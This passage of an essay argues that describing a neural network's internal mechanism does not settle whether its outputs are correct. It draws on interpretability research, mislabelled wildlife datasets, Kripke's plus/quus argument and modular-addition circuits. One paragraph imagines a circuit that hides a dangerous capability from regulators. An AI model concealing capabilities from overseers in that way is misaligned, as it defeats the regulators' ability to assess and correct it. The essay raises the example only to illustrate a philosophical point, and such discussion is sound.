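# Standards of correctness for neural network outputs, and why a description of the mechanism does not supply them

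## What does a description of a network's workings say, and what does it leave open?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training procedure finds the numbers used in these steps, so even the people who build a network usually cannot explain how it does what it does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe how a network arrives at an output. People who use networks also want to know whether the output is correct. Philosophers, more than engineers, dispute how far such a description can help with that.

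A trained network is a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ is the set of learned numbers, or weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. An image classifier ends with one score for each category on a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The category with the highest probability is its output, and that probability serves as a confidence score. ResNet-50, the classifier that *Do You See What I See?* (2022) uses as its example, has fifty layers and 1,000 categories.

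Training requires images that people have labeled. For each image, the procedure computes a penalty, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the label, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After enough repetitions, the network does well on images it was not trained on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every weight and activation exactly and repeat any run, yet still do not understand the system.

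### From input–output records to mechanisms

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term behavioural interpretability for studying a network as a closed box, by collecting pairs of inputs and outputs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ over a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines the activations and weights that produce the output.

The basic unit of a description of a network's workings is the feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the network handles that concept. Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly look for directions in the space instead. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ and $\phi$ is a direction,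 the product $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is active. A well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation, letting the rest of the computation run, and observing the output. They may remove the activation (ablation), replace it with the value from another run (patching) or push it along a chosen direction (steering). When researchers held the Golden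 Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are flows of information between them.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a good example of what a description of a network's workings adds to testing. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. An analysis that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why it outweighs the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name,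 which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation of a network to match its intermediate activations as well as its outputs, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps. The explanation must also be causal and open to refutation. A mechanistic description is therefore an account of a network's internal parts and the causal steps by which they produce its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". Taken literally, this contrast excludes what a part is *for* from the description. But they also want explanations at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which covers the goal of a computation and why it is appropriate. These two requirements are in tension, and much of the dispute about correctness depends on which one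 takes priority.

### A raccoon labelled "cat"

The Caltech Camera Traps collection holds 292,732 images from 143 locations in the American Southwest. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) lists "raccoon" and "cat" among its labels. A classifier trained on these images might return "cat" with a confidence of 0.90 for a new photo of a raccoon.

Suppose that researchers explain this label completely. The animal has turned away and a log hides its ringed tail. Directions that respond to rings stay near zero, directions that respond to upright ears and a low furry body rise, and a circuit in the late layers carries them into the score for "cat". To check this explanation, the researchers raise the ring direction by hand, and the output changes to "raccoon". Real accounts fall well short of this. Barez and colleagues stress that an analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others. They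 cite small networks trained on group operations in algebra, for which researchers published one explanation of the learned algorithm, then a rival, and then a third that showed both to be incomplete. If an account did explain everything about the label, would it include the fact that the label is an error?

A description of a network's workings leaves open whether its output is true. Suppose a network labels a camera image "cat" when no cat is there. On another night, a cat sits in the same spot, and by chance the camera records exactly the same pixels. Because the network is deterministic, its activations and output are the same on both nights. The output is true only on the second night, and the difference lies in what was in front of the camera, not in the network.

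Extending the causal account beyond the network, so that it runs from the raccoon through the light and the lens to the label "cat", does not establish that anything went wrong. For that, one must add that the word "cat" applies to cats and not to raccoons, and that the output is supposed to name the animal in the picture. Someone who calls "cat" an error is comparing the output with a standard of correctness, which is whatever an output is measured against when it is called right or wrong.

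Published explanations of a network's mistakes depend on a comparison with the correct labels, which is easy to overlook. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), a preprint on a training method, has a table that traces an image classifier's most frequent confusions to particular layers. Cats came out as dogs because of "face shape, furry texture" in one group of layers, and deer as dogs because of brown texture in the first. The table also has a column headed "True". Without that column, the other entries would still explain the outputs, but a reader couldn't tell that the outputs were mistakes, since a cat-shaped face and furry texture would explain a correct "cat" equally well.

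The word "feature" can also hide the comparison. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use it both for an internal part of the network and for the thing in the world that the part stands for. They treat what determines which thing a part stands for as an open question. If the researchers in the raccoon case report that "the cat feature" fired, they seem to be reporting a mistake, but they would not if they reported only that this direction rose and that score went up. Barez and colleagues add that a name such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice. Theories of misrepresentation are attempts to justify such names by explaining when an internal state is wrong about the world.

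The gap also arises in cases that don't involve labels. Williams and colleagues describe three imaginary circuits that all withhold information: one hides a dangerous capability from regulators, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one holds back a diagnosis to send a user with chest pain to emergency care. With a detailed enough description, a developer could tell the three apart, since they respond to different inputs. But the developer could not learn from it that the circuit that deceives regulators should be removed and the other two kept.

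### Which standard?

People who call an output wrong may be comparing it with different things, and those comparisons can give different results. Suppose, for example, that the raccoon photograph was one of the training images and that an annotator had mistakenly labeled it "cat".

| Standard | What the output is compared with | "Cat", for the mislabelled raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The animal in front of the camera | Wrong |
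| Designer's specification | What the designers wanted the network to do | Wrong if they wanted species names; harmless if they only wanted to discard empty frames |
| Training objective | The penalty that training lowers | Good: a penalty of 0.11 |
| Proper function | What the output is for, as fixed by the selection, training or design that explains why it is there | Disputed: it depends on whether training selected the output for marking cats or for marking whatever annotators call cats |
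| Answer key | The recorded label | Right |
| Calibration | The share of correct outputs among all those with the same confidence | No verdict on a single output |

The training penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the photograph's label, "cat". The network gave "cat" 0.90, so the penalty is 0.11. If it had given 0.90 to "raccoon", the correct answer, and only 0.05 to "cat", the penalty would have been 3.00. Training on this photograph therefore pushes the weights toward the wrong answer.

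Calibration, roughly the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right, also differs from the other standards because it presupposes some other way of judging whether each output is correct. If nine in ten of the outputs with confidence 0.90 are right, the raccoon may be among the one in ten that are wrong, and the network can still be well calibrated.

Errors in answer keys are common enough to matter. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* estimates up to 5% annotation error in the camera-trap images, even though expert biologists labelled them. For the Caltech collection, that would mean as many as 14,600 images. Error rates are higher in parts of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection for testing classifiers. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed its 13,450 validation images of wild animals with ecologists and found 12% of the labels incorrect,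 and over 90% in some classes. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes a case like the raccoon's, in which GoogLeNet, an older classifier, labelled eleven images "tiger" where the key had "tiger cat". All eleven count as errors under the key, although the animals do look like tigers.

Sometimes none of the labels a classifier can give is correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports voles and tayras (a relative of the weasel) among the images for weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. ImageNet-1k has no class for either animal, but a classifier must still choose one of the classes it has. *Weakly Supervised Faster-RCNN+FPN to classify animals in camera trap images* (2022) shows the same problem with a palm cockatoo, a bird missing from the network's training data. Whether an image has a correct label may also depend on how much doubt is tolerated. In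 *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models on labels that all volunteers had agreed on and others on labels with 66% agreement, so a photograph that divided the volunteers could have a label under one rule and none under the other.

Even when the answer key is perfect, judging an output by its truth can give a different result from judging it by the designer's purpose. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) considers a self-driving car in Australia that encounters a kangaroo. The labels "bottle" and "boy" are equally false, but a car that classifies the kangaroo as a boy will stop, so for driving "boy" is a tolerable answer and "bottle" a dangerous one. People can also disagree about what the true answer is. Buckner (2021), for example, argues that networks' outputs on adversarial examples,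 which are inputs altered to fool them, may be correct.

A causal account of a network's outputs can be useful even when some of the training labels are faulty. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) examined a classifier that misclassified 15 of 181 antelope images, 12 of them as deer. The method traced the mistakes to training images that contained antelopes but were labeled as other animals. One of these images showed both an elephant and an antelope and was labeled "elephant". That label is true but incomplete, and it counts as a defect only for someone who wants the network to find antelopes.

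### Three positions

The boldest view is that a description of the mechanism is enough to determine which outputs are correct. Once researchers have found the algorithm a network runs, they can separate the outputs that follow from it from those caused by an error in running it. In the same way, an engineer who has worked out that a chip adds numbers can call "5" a fault when the inputs are 2 and 2. The raccoon labeled "cat" is a problem for this view, because the algorithm may produce that label even when it runs without error. Defenders of the view must either accept that the label is then correct, which few users of a wildlife camera would, or measure the network against a better algorithm than the one it runs and explain why that algorithm is the right one.

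On a more moderate view, the description does determine correctness once one adds facts about the network's history or use. Beckmann and Queloz set out two versions of this view. Some philosophers think it is enough that third parties assess the outputs as right or wrong, which they do both in training and after release. Others appeal to function. If training selected an internal state because it tracked cats, then the state's function is to track cats, and it is an error when a raccoon activates it. The mislabelled photographs test this second version, because training rewarded agreement with the labels, and the labels matched cats only most of the time. Its defenders therefore have to explain why the state's function is to mark cats rather than whatever annotators called cats.

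The remaining view is that no such addition is enough, because facts about what a network does, what it was rewarded for or how people respond to it are all facts about what happens, and they leave open what ought to have happened. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) does not go this far, but it gives a reason to take the view seriously. It distinguishes conforming to a norm from taking part in one, which involves giving explanations and responding to corrections, and holds that current language systems only conform. It rejects the suggestion that high enough accuracy would remove the difference, because this assumes that a single set of correct norms is already present in the datasets used to measure accuracy. A classifier that matched the camera-trap key perfectly would also have matched the annotators' mistakes, including the "cat" that one of them typed for a raccoon. Those who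 hold that description never suffices must still explain where the authority of a standard comes from, if not from how people in fact use and correct one another's labels.

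## Can a network's outputs settle which rule it should follow?

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that facts about what a system does cannot determine what it ought to do, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of his wording. Kripke wrote about people and the words they use, but his main example is addition, so the argument carries over easily to a network that adds numbers.

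### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has added many pairs of numbers, but never a number as large as 57. (Every real person has some such limit, because a lifetime has room for only finitely many sums. Kripke chose 57 to keep the example small.) A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5. He accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he suggests that in the past she did not use "plus" for addition. She used it for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

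$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her earlier sums involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same results, so her record fits both functions equally well. If she meant quus all along, 5 agrees with her past usage and 125 is a mistake.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which the answer 125 can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, whatever anyone thinks. It is correct as a use of the word "plus" only if "plus" stands for addition, which the sceptic disputes. Kripke agreed that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and the sceptic asks which one.

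She might point to the method she learned as a child, which was to add $x$ and $y$ by counting out $x$ marbles and $y$ marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic can then raise the same doubt about "count". Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. If she explains "count" with another instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret the words in that instruction too.

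### What she would have said

A more promising answer appeals to the sums she would do if asked, not only the sums she has done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would shatter if someone did. Similarly, the woman may have been disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" long before anyone asked. On the dispositional theory of meaning, meaning addition by "plus" consists in being disposed to give the sum. Someone who meant quus would be disposed to answer 5, so the theory seems to distinguish the two.

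Kripke replied that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore move the threshold and define a function, sometimes called skaddition, that equals the sum for all numbers she can add and 5 for the rest. Every answer she would give fits both addition and skaddition.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to "19 + 19". Most people would say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. On the dispositional theory, however, Smith means whatever function matches his answers. That function is addition without carrying, for which 28 is correct. To call 28 a mistake, we would need some basis other than his answers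 for saying what he means, and the theory offers none.

Kripke thought that the objections from finiteness and error rested on a deeper one, that meaning concerns what a person should answer and dispositions only what she would answer. But neither objection depends on it. Both try to show that dispositions pick out the wrong function or no particular function, which would be a serious defect even if meaning had nothing to do with what a person should answer.

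### Ideal conditions

Defenders of the theory can say that by dispositions they always meant what the woman would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and nothing to distract her.

Kripke asked how the theory's defenders would define ideal conditions. They could do it in purely physical terms, by supposing that the speaker's brain had a great deal of extra matter in it. But nobody knows what she would say then. She might go insane, or start answering by a rule like quus. They could instead define ideal conditions as those in which she could carry out her intentions about "plus" for numbers of any length, which makes "ideal" mean "suitable for answering correctly". She would then certainly give the sum, but only if she intends addition, and that is what the theory was supposed to establish.

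The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to defend the physical description. A glass would decay before anyone could get it to Alpha Centauri, yet it makes sense to say that it would break there if struck. Blackburn suggested that we can likewise say the woman's habits with short numbers extend to numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that a glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but nobody thinks she has the potential to be world champion for that reason.

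Jared Warren (2020) concentrated on error. He calls a situation normal if nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with the person's thinking. On his account, she means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones shrinks toward zero as she answers more questions. These conditions don't mention meaning. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a clearheaded person who gives the sum might mean addition and be right, or might mean some function like quus and be regularly wrong. To exclude every function of that kind, the definition of "normal" would have to require that she means addition.

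This objection is weaker than it looks, because Warren can reply that meaning addition is nothing more than having a stable, clearheaded disposition to give the sum, so the second possibility is not real. Smith is a harder case for him. If Smith forgets to carry even when he is sober and well rested, Warren has to accept that 28 is the right answer by Smith's own rule.

### Simplicity and naturalness

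David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), accepted the obvious reply to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while following quus means doing something different. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Addition is not perfectly natural, but quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two unlike cases with an "or". In his view, when a person's usage fits several functions, her word stands for the most natural of them.

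Boghossian doubted that a notion of naturalness designed for physical properties such as electric charge also applies to mathematical functions. Others have objected that people know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which hypothesis about their usage is simplest. This second objection has little force in the case of a network, because how its outputs should be marked does not depend on self-knowledge.

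It is better to test whether naturalness picks out the right rule in cases where the intended rule is known. It does so for the raccoon in the camera-trap photograph. Being a cat is a more natural property than being whatever certain annotators called a cat, so by this standard the label "cat" is wrong. Naturalness does less well in computing, where engineers often want functions that resemble quus. Image software commonly stores pixel brightness as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255 and adds with a ceiling, so that 200 + 100 gives 255. Other eight-bit programs wrap around after 255, so that 200 + 100 gives 44. Both functions are less natural than addition, but each is correct where engineers intend it. Naturalness is a sensible default when nobody has specified a rule, but a specification overrides it.

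James Shaw (2023) defends a version of Lewis's reply that does not rely on the theory of natural properties. On his view, "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular continuation of "the clearly good applications we make". To apply this view to a network, someone must first decide which of its outputs are good, and only then ask how those outputs continue most regularly.

A network's bias toward simple rules does not settle which rule it should follow. For *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. The ordinary version got no sums right at 23 and 24 digits. Another version, which received extra signals about which digits belonged in the same column but none about carrying, got 34.2% right. Both versions learned from correct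 sums of the same lengths, but they continued differently because the researchers had built a different bias into one of them. Judging that bias to be better already assumes that the network should add.

### How this differs from Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to be like the past. Applied to the woman's sums, his question is how anyone can predict her next answer from her earlier ones. Kripke's sceptic asks instead which answer would be *right*, even if she remembers everything she has ever done and has access to every fact about her own mind. Most commentators therefore take his doubt to be about whether there is any fact to know, though Hannah Ginsborg reads it as a doubt about knowledge.

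A result from learning theory shows the difference between Hume's problem and Kripke's. Suppose someone reading an endless list of numbers wants to know whether all of them are positive. If she assumes they are until she meets one that is not, she will reach the truth after at most one change of mind, though she may never know that she has reached it. This offers some reassurance against Hume's doubts about induction. As Barman and colleagues point out, it doesn't answer Kripke, because it assumes that "positive" keeps the same meaning however long the list gets.

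### A network whose every output is known

One can suppose far more knowledge of a network than anyone has of a person. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It accepts only a limited number of tokens in one input, so the number of possible inputs is finite. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, each input has a single output, which anyone with the weights could in principle compute. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and running a small network on all of them would be a large but feasible job. There are about $8 \times 10^{69}$ pairs of 35-digit numbers. No computer could run the network on all of those, but the weights also determine their outputs.

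A complete table of the network's outputs would remove Hume's problem for this network, since nothing would be left to predict. It would also remove Kripke's starting point, because nobody would have to guess from earlier sums what the network would return for 68 + 57. Barman and colleagues object to dispositional theories by asking how one could know that a system has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. With the table, one could check this for every sum the network can read.

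The argument from finiteness still holds, but it loses most of its importance. The table stops at the longest input the network accepts, and addition and skaddition differ only for longer ones. The table therefore can't settle which of the two "+" means for the network, but we don't need to know that to mark the outputs, because every entry gets the same mark under either rule.

The argument from error still applies in full to a table of the network's outputs. Suppose the table lists 28 as the output for 19 + 19. If the rule has to come from the table, the rule is the function the table lists, and the network follows it perfectly, even for 19 + 19. Filling in more of the table only adds more outputs that are correct by this standard. To call 28 a mistake, one has to compare the table with the table of sums, and nothing in the network's outputs determines that the table of sums is the right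 standard.

Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't settle the rule either. It is easy to list sources of interference in a network, such as overheated chips or randomness in the choice of tokens, without mentioning meaning. But removing them won't change the output of a network that returns 28 even on a perfect computer. Excluding that output would require counting as ideal only the inputs that the network adds correctly, which again assumes that it should add.

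The most reasonable reply is statistical, and takes the rule to be the simplest function that fits almost all of the outputs, but that judgement draws on more than the table of outputs. If a network gave the sum for all but three of the 8.1 billion pairs, engineers would say that it adds and sometimes fails, rather than that it faithfully computes a function with three exceptions, and they would nearly always be right. But suppose that a bank trains a network to add up a customer's charges and stop at a legal maximum, which very few customers reach. Addition is the simplest function that fits almost all of its outputs, so on the statistical reading the few capped totals would look like errors, even though they are the outputs that the bank most needs to be right. The table also leaves open how many exceptions to forgive, and whether rare inputs should count as much as common ones.

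In practice, the standard comes from the people who use the network. A person who types "68 + 57" into a language model means addition by "+", so 125 is the correct reply whether or not the model means anything. One can therefore accept that a network's outputs do not fix its rule without accepting that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes the person's "+" stand for addition. Kripke's own reply appealed to agreement within a community.

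Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. According to Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, right and wrong cannot be measured in a network's hardware, and an internal pattern is right only relative to an outside idea of what the network should do. Tanswell and Berg (2025) apply the rule-following paradox to mathematical proofs written by language models. They argue that such proofs cannot give properly mathematical justification, even when a computer or a person checks them. Their claim is about what a reader is entitled to believe. A computer can still verify that a proof obeys the rules of a formal system, however the model came to write it.

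### An experiment with long sums

Barman and colleagues published their paper in October 2026. Besides the training experiment, it reports tests on ten models with 135 million to 70 billion weights, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. They argue that a good score on a fixed set of questions does not show that a model has learned a rule, so they tested whether models could state a rule and keep applying it as the inputs changed.

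One test used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, $(a-b-c)d$. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for $17 each. When asked for the second answer directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%.

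The researchers then enlarged the quantities so that the biggest had 13 digits, and Qwen3-32B's score dropped to 43.5%. Finding the formula was not the main obstacle, since on the 191 problems for which the model had the right formula, it solved 181 with the original quantities but only 90 with the enlarged ones. Without a formula, it solved just 36.4% of the enlarged problems.

In another test, the prompt gave the models a rule for addition. They were to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, keep the new carry, remove the last digit from each number, and repeat until no digits were left. They had to record every step and then give the sum. The rule is the same for numbers of any length, and longer numbers just take more repetitions. This test apparently covered five of the ten models, with 100 problems at each length. Qwen3-32B got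 90% of the sums right at five digits and 39% at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero over the same range.

Many of the correct sums did not come from the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers at five digits, only 24 followed a correct record of the steps. That number may be too high, because an appendix to the paper reports no correct execution, even under more lenient marking. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, and its last recorded step would give 100,000. It then answered 96,460, which is the correct sum but doesn't follow from the steps it wrote down. Bikić and Mukherjee give a human parallel in which a person who is silent in a cemetery may be following a rule of reverence, or may have a sore throat.

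Whether this one response is correct depends on what one compares it with:

| Standard | Verdict on the response to 55,900 + 40,560 |
|---|---|
| Addition | Right: the sum is 96,460 |
| The procedure in the prompt | Wrong from the second digit onward |
| Quus | Wrong: the answer should be 5 |
| The function the model in fact computes | Right, like all its other responses |

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, dates from 2024, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode. None of the models was a frontier model, and none could use a calculator. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest systems of late 2026 add.

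The fall from 90% to 39% is a failure only by the standard of addition. At 35 digits, 61 of Qwen3-32B's 100 answers differed from the sum. If the standard had been the function that the model computes, the same answers would have scored 100% at every length. The researchers took the correct answers from arithmetic, which they say they chose because "the correct extension of each rule is independently specified". Their experiment assumes that addition is the task and measures competence, meaning how well the models carry out a task that someone else has defined.

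For the same reason, the results do not confirm Kripke's argument. The plus/quus problem implies nothing about how accurate anyone will be, although Barman and colleagues write that a model that has learned only the regularities of its training data will collapse on longer sums "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's sceptic raises the problem against a woman who has never got a sum wrong, and he could also raise it against a model that scored 100% at 35 digits. The collapse is better evidence for the more ordinary point that success with short sums is a poor guide to success with long ones, which is a difficulty about prediction of the kind Hume raised.

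## Does finding the algorithm inside a network show which outputs are correct?

We cannot tell from a table of a network's outputs that any of them is wrong, but researchers can also examine the steps that produce those outputs. If the steps amount to addition, any answer that differs from the sum looks like a mistake in carrying them out. Researchers have found such procedures in small networks, so we can test this argument on real cases.

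### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to check a network on all of them.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of these pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds.

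The network first places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network uses five circles at once, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers then combine the coordinates of the two inputs. If $\theta$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, these layers use the trigonometric identities

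$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

In effect, this turns the point for $a$ through the angle for $b$. The last layer gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$S(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so all five terms peak together at $c = a+b$ modulo 113. If every weight were 1, the answer 37 to 100 + 50 would score 5, and the answer 5 would score about 1.7. A single circle would separate them much less clearly. On the circle with $k = 14$, the numbers 37 and 5 are close together and would score 1 and 0.98.

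The score formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly. This mechanistic description is unusually complete, and someone who had never been told the task could work out from it that the network does modular addition. But we can't tell from this network whether the algorithm sets the standard of correctness, because the network almost always gives the sum. We would need cases where the algorithm's output differs from the wanted answer.

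### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also reach the same sums by different routes. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others placed the inputs on circles in the same way but then took the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint indicates the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. For one circle, the two procedures give these scores:

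$$S_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$S_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The researchers used this factor to tell the procedures apart. When they restricted one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

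The Pizza cannot reliably add numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the procedure cannot distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. The Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues describe the use of several circles as error correction. But a system that cannot answer 1 + 7 on the clock face may be carrying out the one-circle Pizza perfectly. The defect is in the algorithm, and we can see it only by comparing the algorithm with addition.

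McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare them to a standard search method written with either a queue or a linked list. They model the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but the circles do a similar job. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number common to the groups on all the circles. The number of circles needed to distinguish it clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

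If they are right, whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description keeps. Suppose that damage to a Clock network made it average its inputs but left all its sums correct. The network would still be following its algorithm under an abstract description, but not under a detailed one. Anyone who wants the algorithm to set the standard of correctness must therefore choose a level of detail, though that choice doesn't matter to users who only want correct sums.

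### One pair, two answers

The best test of the reply is a network trained on some false labels. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 pairs for training and replaced 35% of those pairs' labels (about 1,650) with random numbers. They also varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each training step and so discourages complicated solutions.

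| Weight decay | Accuracy on pairs left out of training | Agreement with the training labels | Answers to pairs with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | The false labels |
| 5 | Near 100% | Between 65% and 100% | Some false labels, some true sums |
| 15 | Near 100% | About 65% | The true sums |

With no weight decay, a network learned to add and also memorised the false labels. Different neurons did the two jobs. To tell them apart, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave, as the weights of an adding neuron should. If $\tilde{u}_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in a list of weights, the measure is

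$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^2\right)^2}$$

The measure runs from 1/97 to 1 and is higher for more regular waves. When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least wavelike, the network stopped returning the false labels but could still add. When they started with the most wavelike, it could no longer add but still returned the false labels.

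Suppose someone trains two networks of this kind on the same data for addition modulo 113, in which the pair (100, 50) has the false label 5. The network with strong weight decay answers 37, which is correct as arithmetic but wrong by the answer key. The network with no weight decay answers 5, which is correct only by the answer key.

Suppose we also know both circuits completely. In the network that answers 37, the waves peak at 37 and nothing else changes the answer. In the other network, the waves also peak at 37, but the memorising neurons raise the score for 5 above the score for 37. These facts explain both answers and would let us predict what happens if we delete a neuron. But we can't tell from them whether the networks should match the sums or the labels, and we need to know that to mark either answer wrong.

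The memorised exceptions in the second network are errors in addition. Another network could have the same internal organisation, with a general rule and a store of exceptions, and its exceptions could be correct. For example, a network that forms the past tense of English verbs might have a regular part that adds "-ed" and a memorising part that overrides it for "go" and gives "went". Deleting the memorising neurons would make this network output "goed". The shared organisation therefore does not show that the second network "really" adds and that its memorising neurons cause mistakes.

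### When a network nearly runs an algorithm

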